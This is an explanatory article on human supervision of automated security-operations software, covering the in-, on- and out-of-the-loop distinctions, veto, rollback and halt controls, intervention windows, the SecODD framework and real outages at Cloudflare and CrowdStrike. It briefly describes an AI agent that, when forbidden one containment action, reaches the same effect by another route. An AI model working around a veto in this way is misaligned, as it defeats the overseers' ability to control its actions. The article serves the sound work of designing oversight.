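# Human-on-the-loop supervision of automated security systems and the handling of exceptions

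## What it means to supervise an automated security system

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In computer security, the system is software that reads warnings of possible attacks, dismisses most of them as harmless, and may lock an account or cut a computer off from the network before anyone has looked at the case. A human analyst takes the cases the software hands over and can stop or reverse its actions. Organisations have moved towards this arrangement because there are more warnings than people can read and some attacks spread faster than people can respond.

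The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Their work begins with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that something may be an attack. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools run on individual laptops and servers and record what each program does. Another kind of detection tool, the security information and event management (SIEM) system, gathers records from across the organisation and compares them with rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers who may already be inside.

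### One alert, handled three ways

Suppose an accountant opens an email attachment, and a few seconds later the laptop starts an unfamiliar program that contacts a server abroad. The EDR tool raises an alert.

In a manual SOC, an analyst takes the alert from a list and triages it, which means deciding whether it is harmless, an attack, or in need of more investigation. The analyst follows a runbook, a written procedure, to check whether anyone has reported the server as malicious, whether other laptops have contacted it, and whether the accountant was expecting the attachment. Much depends on local knowledge, since the foreign server may belong to a payroll supplier that the firm hired last week. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers took on analysts' jobs. It reports that analysts weigh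 which machines the business depends on and what its users are like, and that much of what analysts know is not written down. If no innocent explanation holds up, a second analyst moves to containment, which means acting to limit the attack. Here, the second analyst disables the accountant's account and isolates the laptop from the network, to which it has stayed connected until then.

A playbook, a predefined sequence of steps that software runs in response to an alert, removes most of the waiting. The playbook looks up the server, checks the other laptops and then branches. If the server is on a list of known malicious addresses and the laptop is an ordinary one, the software isolates the laptop and opens a ticket. Otherwise, it passes the alert to an analyst with the findings attached. Someone has to write every branch in advance, and an attack that the writer did not foresee goes to an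 analyst by default or, worse, falls into the branch for harmless events.

An AI agent here is a language model with access to the same tools and no fixed order of steps. It can read the laptop's records, find out who else received the attachment, form an explanation and look for evidence against it. Then it closes the alert with a written reason, isolates the laptop, or hands the case over. An agent copes better with cases that no playbook covers, but its supervisor has to judge particular decisions, often after the fact. An analyst can read a playbook's rule before it runs, whereas language models, as Albanese and colleagues point out, may give different outputs for identical inputs and sometimes fabricate information.

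### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene.

Engineers studied the middle arrangement, under the name of supervisory control, decades before SOCs adopted it. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and a computer operates the machinery. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate the sensors and mechanical arms of undersea vehicles, especially vehicles that could do part of the work themselves. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) lists the five jobs that Thomas Sheridan assigned to the person: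 planning, teaching the system what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Discussions of being "on the loop" tend to focus on monitoring and intervening, but an analyst probably affects the system's behaviour more by spending a minute telling it that it may close every alert from a certain scanner than by watching the screen for a week.

Aviation researchers made the same distinction between management by consent, where the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and management by exception, where it can start actions on its own and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. A SOC on a busy day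 is also short of time and has a high workload, but some of its tasks, such as isolating a server, can matter a great deal.

Management by exception is older than computers. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it to industrial management and quotes Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted an assistant to go through all reports before they reached the manager and point out the unusually good and bad results. From the 1970s, software was used to do this filtering.

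Writing on autonomous weapons defines the loop terms most plainly. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguished three kinds of robot: those that select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, classifies weapons differently. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

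The Pentagon treats a human's power to override an autonomous machine as a safeguard that does not make the machine less autonomous. This is the more useful way to think about a SOC because it directs attention to whether the safeguard works. The earlier text of the Pentagon's Directive allowed human-supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", though not to select people as targets. Speed and volume also push SOCs toward supervised autonomy.

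The Directive does not set rules for security software, however. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that cyber weapons are exempt and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) corrects the same misunderstanding about a "human in the loop" in the revised version, which Horowitz helped oversee as a Pentagon official.

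### One system, several levels of autonomy

A security operations centre (SOC) rarely has the same level of human involvement in all its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set each one independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

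Engineers commonly describe degrees of automation with a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan. In the version that Dekker and Woods reproduce, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a shortlist, then one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. At levels 8 and 9 supervision depends on whether the person checks on the system, and at level 10 there is no supervision.

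In the example of the accountant's laptop, software gathers and analyses the records in every case. If it concludes that the program was harmless, it may close the alert and leave only a log entry, which is level 8. If it concludes that the laptop is under attack, it may isolate the machine and notify an analyst at once, which is level 7. For the payroll server, the same software may have to wait for an analyst's approval, which is level 5. So the system is autonomous in triage, supervised in containing laptops, and dependent on approval for servers. A single answer to whether "the SOC" has a human in the loop would be misleading, because it would not be true of all three.

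*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation into five levels for SOCs. Its examples are clear, but comparing its loop labels with the definitions above shows that the labels are inconsistent.

| Level | What the system does | Label in the scheme | Position by the definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|
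| 0 | Nothing; analysts read records and block attackers by hand | None | No automation to supervise |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Human in control | In the loop |
| 2 | Starts routine responses, but waits for approval on critical servers and privileged accounts | On the loop | In the loop for the critical actions |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines; refers uncertain or novel cases | "In the loop" in the heading, "on the loop" in the description | On the loop |
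| 4 | Handles incidents from start to finish; analysts audit now and then | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

The scheme also has a formula for how much autonomy a task should get. With complexity C, risk R and trust T each between 0 and 1, and with weights λ₁ and λ₂, autonomy is

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

and human control is whatever remains, H = 1 − A. The direction is sensible: complexity and risk lower autonomy, and trust raises it. The consequences are less so. If the two weights add up to 1, the first bracket can never exceed 1, and A can never fall below T. A system with a trust score of 0.8 would therefore get autonomy of at least 0.8, which Mohsin and colleagues place at Level 3, even for the most complex and dangerous action in the building. With complete trust, risk drops out altogether. The equation for H has a different weakness. It treats human control as the leftover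 of autonomy, yet a reliable way to stop an action gives the person more control and leaves the system just as free to act first.

### The example team

This section illustrates these arrangements with numbers from an invented SOC, the example team, which receives 3,000 alerts a day, of which 15 are real attacks. The volume is plausible, since Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The example team's system handles each alert in one of three ways.

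| What the system does | Alerts per day | Real attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the alert without asking | 2,748 | 1 | 2,747 |
| Contains the threat without asking | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Refers the alert to a person | 240 | 4 | 236 |
| Total | 3,000 | 15 | 2,985 |

A false positive is harmless activity classified as an attack. The system produces two a day, and each one leaves an employee without a working computer or account. A false negative is an attack classified as harmless, and the system produces one a day, among the alerts it closes. The 240 referrals are neither, because the system has not classified them.

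People in the field often use "false positive" differently, to mean a harmless alert raised by the detection tool. In that sense, 2,985 of the day's 3,000 alerts, or 99.5%, are false positives. The system wrongly treats 2 of those 2,985 harmless alerts, or 0.07%, as attacks. Published figures also need careful reading, because Mohsin and colleagues give the share of false alerts as up to 80%, 90% and up to 99% in different passages of one article.

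The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, here 15 in 3,000, or 0.5%. A low base rate makes accuracy a poor guide. Software that closed every alert unread would be right 99.5% of the time and catch no attacks. A classifier that correctly identified 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events would flag about 15 attacks and 30 harmless events among the example team's alerts, so two out of three flags would be wrong. The base rate can be much lower in real SOCs, and Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, the example team would see about one attack every three days, and about 99 in 100 of the classifier's flags would be false.

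The 240 referrals are the example team's exceptions, the cases that the system does not settle by itself and hands to a person. One in 60 is an attack. Dekker and Woods would use the word more strictly. They call a disturbance in the process an anomaly, and reserve "exception" for the judgement that whoever is in charge of a situation is handling it badly, or soon will be. The difference matters here because the system makes three mistakes a day, two wrongful containments and one missed attack, and an analyst who works only through the referrals will see none of them.

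### Where the definitions strain

Suppose the example team changed its rules so that the system had to ask before each of its 12 daily containments, and the analyst on duty approved all 12. That analyst is in the loop by definition, yet two blameless employees still lose the use of their machines. A high approval rate does not prove neglect, though. A careful analyst would approve 10 of the 12, and with a better system perhaps 99 in 100; people who supervise AI coding agents also see mostly sound requests. Careful and careless analysts differ in how they handle bad requests, which may be too rare to show the difference. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) addressed a similar problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was technically on the loop but supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the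 loop. By the same reasoning, an analyst who approves requests regardless of the evidence is only nominally in the loop.

When a system shows a countdown before acting, whether the human is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if nobody responds, regardless of the countdown's length. Suppose the screen shows that the system will isolate the payroll server in 60 seconds unless someone cancels. Although this looks like a request for permission, it is level 6 on Sheridan's list and the human is on the loop, because the server goes offline if nobody answers. If the request instead lapsed after 60 seconds, the human would be in the loop.

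The length of the countdown affects how useful the veto is. An analyst who needs four minutes to find out what the server does can only guess if the countdown lasts one minute, and an analyst who is on the telephone cannot veto at all. How much the length matters depends on the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. If the team can reconnect the server before that evening's payroll run, the window is hours long and the countdown hardly matters. But if the server controls a machine that fails within seconds of losing its connection, the analyst can prevent the harm only during the countdown.

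Silent closure is the case most likely to escape notice. The example team's system closes 2,748 alerts a day. If it sends no notice of them and nobody opens the log, the human is out of the loop for 92% of the day's alerts, even if the same person supervises every containment closely. Closing an alert is an action because it ends the search for an attacker. Its errors are also harder to notice than those of containment, because nobody calls the help desk about a dismissed attack as an employee would about a laptop that stopped working.

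A log alone does not put the analyst back on the loop, because an analyst who can reopen a closed alert still needs a reason to look at it. Regularly checking a sample of closed alerts comes closer. Whether these checks count as supervision of individual cases or only as an audit depends again on the intervention window. A check the next morning may be soon enough to stop a slow theft of documents but far too late to stop ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment.

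### How far SOCs have gone

There is little independent evidence on how many SOCs have automated triage. In May 2026, Albanese and colleagues described AI assistants for SOCs as only beginning to emerge in commercial platforms, mostly with models trained on historical data. Ndichu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2026, selected 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset included evidence from production use or field trials. In research on linking related alerts into a single incident, nearly all the representative studies used public test data or simulations. Much of the published work therefore shows how methods perform on benchmarks, but not how they perform in a working SOC, where the network and attackers keep changing.

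The adoption figures in circulation come from sellers. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs and has an interest in high numbers. In the survey, 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. An investigation that ends in a recommendation still leaves a person in the loop, so the second figure doesn't measure how many SOCs let software close alerts or isolate machines without asking.

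## Stopping, overriding and undoing an automated action

An analyst who disagrees with the system can override it, replacing its decision with their own, in several ways. The analyst can veto an action before it happens, such as the isolation of an accountant's laptop. The analyst can also interrupt a longer playbook while it is running, or roll it back afterward by undoing its actions and restoring the earlier state. If the mistake seems likely to recur, the analyst can narrow the system's authority, for instance by requiring it to ask before isolating any machine in the finance department. The last resort is to halt the whole system. These overrides require different information and mechanisms, and each leaves some loss that cannot be recovered.

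### From veto to full halt

To veto an action, the supervisor has to see it before it happens, along with the machine or account it will affect, the evidence for it, what will stop working and how much time remains. The system has to hold the command back and check for a veto immediately before sending it. A veto should cover the purpose of the action as well as the particular command. An AI agent forbidden to isolate the payroll server might try to contain the same suspected attack by disabling the account the server runs under, which would also stop payroll. Waiting for a veto delays the response, and if the attack is real, the theft of any files taken during the delay cannot be undone.

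Stopping an automated response partway can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. For example, a playbook that replaces a stolen database password might set a new password on the database, send it to the applications that use the database, and then end all open sessions. If an analyst stops it after the first step, any application that tries to reconnect is locked out, while an intruder who is already connected stays connected. The supervisor therefore needs to see which steps have finished and what state the systems are in, and the playbook needs safe stopping points between steps. Some commands cannot be recalled because another company's system, such as a cloud login service, is already carrying them out.

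To roll back an action, the system must have recorded the earlier state and have permission to restore it. The supervisor also has to know what else has changed since. If a colleague removed some of the accountant's access rights an hour after the system disabled the account, restoring the saved copy would give those rights back without warning. Services also need to restart in the right order, since an application that starts before its database may fail again. Even a perfect rollback restores only the settings. The laptop rejoins the network in seconds, but the accountant has still lost the morning and any unsaved work in a program that the software shut down. Reopening a wrongly closed alert restores the case file but doesn't undo what the intruder did while it was closed.

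The reason to narrow the system's authority is usually a pattern of errors. If the system wrongly isolates machines in the finance department three times in one week, each decision may look defensible on the evidence, so the supervisor needs to see them together. The new limit can exclude certain machines, require approval for certain actions or cap their number, say at five isolations an hour. It should work by withdrawing permissions, because a language model may not follow a sentence added to its instructions. Narrowing the system's authority doesn't repair harm already done, and it leaves people with more cases to handle.

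Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, would give part of this job to software. In their design, one component weighs uncertainty, disagreement among several AI agents and operational risk to decide case by case whether to grant authority to act. When it withholds authority, the system escalates, waits or gathers more evidence. Software can adjust authority much faster than a person. But a system that assigns too much confidence to its verdict is also likely to be wrong about how much authority it should have, so people still need to set limits from outside the system.

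A full halt makes sense when the supervisor no longer trusts the system at all, or can't tell which of its actions to trust. The supervisor has to see what will go unprotected. For the example team, 125 unsorted alerts would arrive every hour, with a real attack among them every 96 minutes on average. A halt does not release laptops the system has already isolated, and releasing them may become harder if the only release button is inside the halted software. Both the stop and release controls should work independently of the system. The stop control also needs protection, because an intruder would want the system off.

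### When nobody answers

A request for approval or a countdown to action needs a rule for what happens if the analyst doesn't respond. When the analyst is busy, acting by default lets a wrongful containment proceed, while waiting by default lets a real attack continue.

A rough comparison shows which is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed containment is correct, *A* the harm if a real attack continues until someone answers, and *W* the harm of a wrongful containment. Acting on silence does less expected harm when

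(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *A*, or equivalently *W* / *A* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

Ten of the example team's 12 daily containments are correct, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is 5. When nobody answers a request for approval, containment is therefore the better default unless a wrongful containment would do more than five times the harm of an uncontained attack. It plainly wouldn't for an accountant's laptop, but it might for a computer that controls a chemical process, so an unanswered request to contain that computer should lapse.

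A weakness of the calculation is that attackers can influence *p*. If they know that the system locks accounts unless somebody objects, they can fake an attack on the finance director's account to get the director locked out. They can exploit a system that waits for approval by attacking at three in the morning or hiding the request among many others. Silence is also ambiguous, because the analyst may have read the request and agreed, may be asleep, or may never have received it. A system that requires an explicit acknowledgement can at least distinguish these cases, and it can try a second person when the first does not respond.

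A less disruptive action is often available while waiting. For example, blocking the laptop's connection to the one suspicious server lets the accountant keep working. But an intruder can still use a different server, so the block provides only minutes of protection and does not resolve the incident.

### The intervention window

The supervisor has to do all of this within the intervention window, while the harm is still preventable. An intervention succeeds only if

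time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm.

The time available to correct a wrongful containment depends on how soon it disrupts the business. A shop that can't take card payments loses money from the first minute, while isolating a meeting-room computer may harm nobody until the next meeting. If an attack has been dismissed, or a necessary containment is still waiting for approval, the time available depends on how fast the intruder moves.

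The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time from breaking into one machine to reaching another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), announcing its *2026 Global Threat Report*, put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 1 hour and 58 minutes in its 2018 report. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave within four minutes of the break-in. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar average of 34 minutes, down from 48 the year before. Its fastest breakout took four minutes, and its fastest data theft came six minutes after entry. Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, and an average breakout time leaves out the intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, but the averages from these two separate sets of cases are both about half an hour.

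During 2026 AI agents began to make breakout time look dated as a measure. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from it but has not agreed on a replacement. The company estimates that a human attacker at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. In July an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

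Microsoft's annual report, dated October 1, 2026, describes the same trend. According to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), AI has cut from days to minutes the time intruders need to find passwords, move between machines and remove data. Coker gives no more exact figure. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

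Defenders' times are harder to find because few organisations publish them. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, published its times after attackers broke into its ticketing system in September 2026 and let AI agents run the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. Faster detection would therefore have saved at most 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours. A staffed SOC should respond far faster overall, since the volunteers had to assemble in person.

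Suppose that at three in the afternoon the example team's payroll server starts sending a large file to an address it has never used. In one case, the address belongs to the firm's new payroll supplier, the system isolates the server by mistake, and the firm will miss payday unless the file arrives by four. In the other, an intruder is stealing the file, and the system waits for permission to isolate the server. The analyst's times below are invented, and the intruder's time is CrowdStrike's average.

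| Minutes | Reversing a wrongful isolation | Approving a necessary isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 12 | 12 |
| Understand what the server is doing | 15 | 15 |
| Decide, with the server's owner | 10 | 10 |
| Take effect | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 38 |
| Time to harm | 60 | 29 |
| Margin | 15 to spare | 9 too late |

Analysts working at the same pace can correct the system in time but are too slow to authorise its actions beforehand. This is probably the best argument for letting software act first, but it holds only where the action can be undone before the deadline. The second column also overstates how much time the analyst has, because breakout time is measured from the break-in, which happened some time before the alert, and an intruder already on the payroll server can steal the payroll without moving to another machine.

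The outcome in the first column could also easily change. If the analyst is working on another case and notices the message after 30 minutes instead of 12, the total rises to 63 minutes and the wages are late. An analyst who has done little but watch for weeks may also need more than 15 minutes to understand the situation. A team therefore needs to know how long its slow interventions take, from first sign to final effect, which is much more useful than knowing the average.

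### SecODD: putting the limits in writing

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, try to turn these questions into things that an auditor can check. They borrow from the regulation of self-driving vehicles, where an "operational design domain" sets out the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Their Security ODD does the same for defensive software. It is a set of permitted combinations,

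ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A stands for classes of assets, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive responses. The system may act only if the whole combination is in the set. Permission to isolate test machines during normal working hours does not extend to isolating them in the middle of a migration.

In Kang and colleagues' worked example, the software may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single machines. It may do so on machines outside live production, during supervised normal operation or approved quiet periods, and where the data are not sensitive. It may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it may only advise. An extra rule, Φ, can extend the domain in some circumstances. For example, a severe sign of ransomware, combined with a fresh check that the system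 itself is intact, may temporarily allow the software to isolate production machines.

At any moment the system is in one of four control states.

| State | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook waiting for an analyst's sign-off |
| s₁, reversible automated | Act by itself if it can roll back within a set time, τ_R | Quarantining one machine for some minutes |
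| s₂, high-impact automated | Act under prior authorisation, with compulsory review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical service runs under |
| s₃, halt | Nothing beyond a minimum-risk set of functions | An agent that a supervisor has suspended |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates move the system from one state to another. By the definitions in section 1, a person is in the loop in s₀ and on the loop in s₁. In s₂, the person's role depends on whether the review comes soon enough to prevent harm.

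The framework's most useful idea is to treat human oversight as a quantity that a team can measure. The intervention probability is

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t],

the chance that someone with the authority and knowledge to override the system does so within a time limit τ_O, given the control state and the time. Teams would estimate it from records of how quickly people acknowledged requests, whether the override channel was working, and who was on call. Suppose the example team holds 40 drills by day and 40 by night, with a limit of 15 minutes, and an analyst overrides the system in time in 38 of the day drills and 24 of the night ones. P_int is then 0.95 by day and 0.60 by night. The combined figure of about 0.78 would describe neither shift.

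Override latency is the time an override takes. To pass the audit, a team must show that 95% of overrides take no longer than a limit, τ_O, and that two people approved any high-impact action. The 95% requirement is a better test than an average, as the payroll case suggests. But the definition does not base τ_O on how soon harm would occur. A 15-minute limit leaves ample time when wages are due in an hour, but is too long when a machine fails in two minutes. A team could also pass the latency requirement by choosing a limit it already meets.

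After an incident, a further formula organises the search for responsibility:

L = α × [action outside the ODD] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [safe-harbour conditions violated].

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and the organisation or its regulator chooses the weights. L measures how strongly the evidence points to the organisation that deployed the system, and Kang and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a formula for damages. The safe harbour has seven conditions: a declared domain, provision for human review, independent testing, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, prompt safety updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting them gives the organisation evidence that it took due care, but not legal immunity.

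In the first of two invented incidents that illustrate the audit, software detects files being renamed in bulk on an important application server, a sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service account. The renaming turns out to be part of an approved migration, and the response takes down a service that customers use. The action fails the domain test because nobody had entered the migration into the system, but it passes the tests for evidence, override latency and rollback. The proposed remedies are to limit the software to giving advice when information about changes is missing, to require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and to suspend its authority to act if the mistake recurs on the same kind of critical machine.

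The case exposes two weaknesses in the framework. Kang and colleagues place it in s₁, the reversible state, although their own example of s₂ is freezing the service account of a critical system. The flexible rule Φ might also have allowed the isolation, since bulk renaming looks like the kind of severe ransomware sign that widens the domain. The case passes on override and rollback, even though the customers lost their service.

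The second incident is a mass lockout. Maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, and because one-time login codes depend on the time, many legitimate logins fail. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The audit fails on the domain and on human intervention, because the system alerted a person only after it had acted. Kang and colleagues would remove the software's authority to revoke credentials across the organisation and require both a SOC supervisor and the owner of the login system to approve any high-impact action on identities. During maintenance or a clock fault, the system would only give advice, or halt, with milder measures available such as limiting login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

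Kang and colleagues evaluated the framework by applying its rules to the two scenarios, and they say they did not take measurements in any deployed SOC. Nobody has yet shown that teams with a Security ODD make fewer harmful mistakes or reverse them sooner.

### Stop controls in three real outages

The evidence on real stop controls comes from the three outages below, which happened elsewhere in the security industry. In each, a security company quickly sent a change to a very large number of machines and then had to reverse it. None involved an AI agent or a mistaken containment, but a SOC whose software misfired across the whole organisation would also have to reverse a change on many machines.

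| Outage (times in UTC) | Change released | Cause withdrawn | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2, 2019 | 13:42 | 14:07 | Traffic normal by 14:09 |
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | 04:09 | 05:27 | About 99% of sensors online ten days later |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | 08:47 | 09:11 | All traffic restored by 09:12 |

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites. In July 2019 it released a new rule for its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests. The rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing, but running it used up the processing capacity of servers worldwide. The timeline in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) closely fits the terms of the intervention window. The first automatic warning came after three minutes. Engineers first suspected an attack and took another 15 minutes to trace the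 fault to the firewall. Two minutes later they proposed a "global terminate", a switch that disables one component everywhere, and seven minutes after that traffic was back to normal.

Staff spent five of those seven minutes reaching the switch. Cloudflare protected its internal control panel with its own products, which were down, so staff had to use a bypass they had seldom practised. Some had also lost access because a security feature disabled the credentials of people who rarely used the panel, a rule poorly suited to an emergency control. The prepared rollback would not have been quicker, because it required building the whole firewall twice. Stopping the firewall also left customers without it for 45 minutes, until 14:52, although other protections stayed on.

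In December 2025, a stop control triggered an outage at Cloudflare that affected customers accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic. While responding to a newly discovered vulnerability, engineers used a killswitch, built to disable misbehaving rules quickly, to turn off an internal testing tool. According to *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025), they followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch successfully several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule as intended, but older server software then looked for the rule's results, found none and returned errors. This fault had been in the code for years. The change spread within seconds because the system that delivered it did not roll changes out gradually.

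CrowdStrike's failure was much harder to reverse. Its Falcon sensor, an EDR tool, runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates that specify which behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that made the sensor read a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. The program that checked updates was also written to expect 21. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it.

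CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this protected every machine that had not yet received the update. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. A machine that crashes each time it starts may not stay online long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart such machines, preferably on a wired connection, which connects sooner, and to repair by hand those that crashed again. Repairing a machine with an encrypted disk might also require a recovery key. About 97% of sensors were online five days after the outage and about 99% after ten, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

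Withdrawing the faulty change fixed the problem for Cloudflare but not for CrowdStrike. Cloudflare's servers kept running and handled each new request afresh, so they recovered as soon as the bad rule or setting was gone. CrowdStrike's update left machines in a state that persisted after the update was withdrawn, and it cut the connection that would have delivered the repair. Neither company could restore what its customers lost in the meantime, such as a sale that failed at the checkout.

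Before automating a containment action, a SOC can check whether its effect ends when the command ends and whether the affected machine can still receive the command to undo it. Isolating a laptop usually meets both conditions, provided that the EDR tool keeps its own connection open. Disabling accounts in bulk may not, because the list could include the administrators who would re-enable the others. The team would then be locked out by its own protection, as Cloudflare's engineers were in 2019.

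Both companies have since tried to limit how far a bad change can spread before anyone has to intervene. CrowdStrike began to release this kind of update in stages, pausing to measure the effect of each, and gave customers control over when and where they receive it. By May 2026 Cloudflare had done much the same for its settings, with automatic rollback if a release damages traffic. If its software can't read new settings, it now falls back on the last ones that worked. If there are none, it either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, as engineers have chosen in advance for each product. The company also built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. A staged release extends the intervention window more than a faster stop button would, because it delays widespread harm without requiring the person on duty to act. It suits updates better than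 emergency containment, where going slowly gives the intruder time.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act does not specify how quickly the system must stop. It also does not define a safe state for a system that has isolated 40 machines, when releasing them might free an intruder and keeping them isolated might stop the business.

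Most SOC software probably falls outside the requirement. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding, and a product that both blocks intruders and keeps a water pump within safe limits would be unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. Tools that watch for disloyal employees may also be covered by the requirement, because the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates the behaviour of people at work.

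The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The duties don't cover an ordinary alert-handling system, which is outside the list, so a buyer who wants a stop button has to ask for one in the contract.

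## How a system decides which cases to hand to a person

Stop buttons and rollbacks only help with cases that somebody looks at, and in an automated SOC the software largely decides which cases those are. In the example team, the system picked the 240 alerts that analysts read out of the day's 3,000. If it picks badly, nobody will know about the actions that need to be stopped.

### Six kinds of exception

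A case is an exception only if the system leaves it undecided and hands it to a person. An alert that software labels "uncertain" but closes anyway is not an exception, because no person receives it. A notice that the system isolated a laptop a minute ago is not an exception either, because the system has already decided. The system also decided the cases behind the example team's three daily mistakes, so none of those is an exception.

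| Kind | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | No verdict is likely enough to act on | A new program could be an updater or an intruder's tool |
| Conflicting evidence | Sources support different verdicts | A server is on a list of malicious addresses, but 40 laptops use it every day |
| Missing data or failed tool | A check did not run, or its records are incomplete | The laptop's records for the last hour never arrived |
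| Beyond authority | A rule reserves the action for people | Isolating the payroll server |
| High impact | A mistake would do too much harm | Locking the finance director's account an hour before a deadline |
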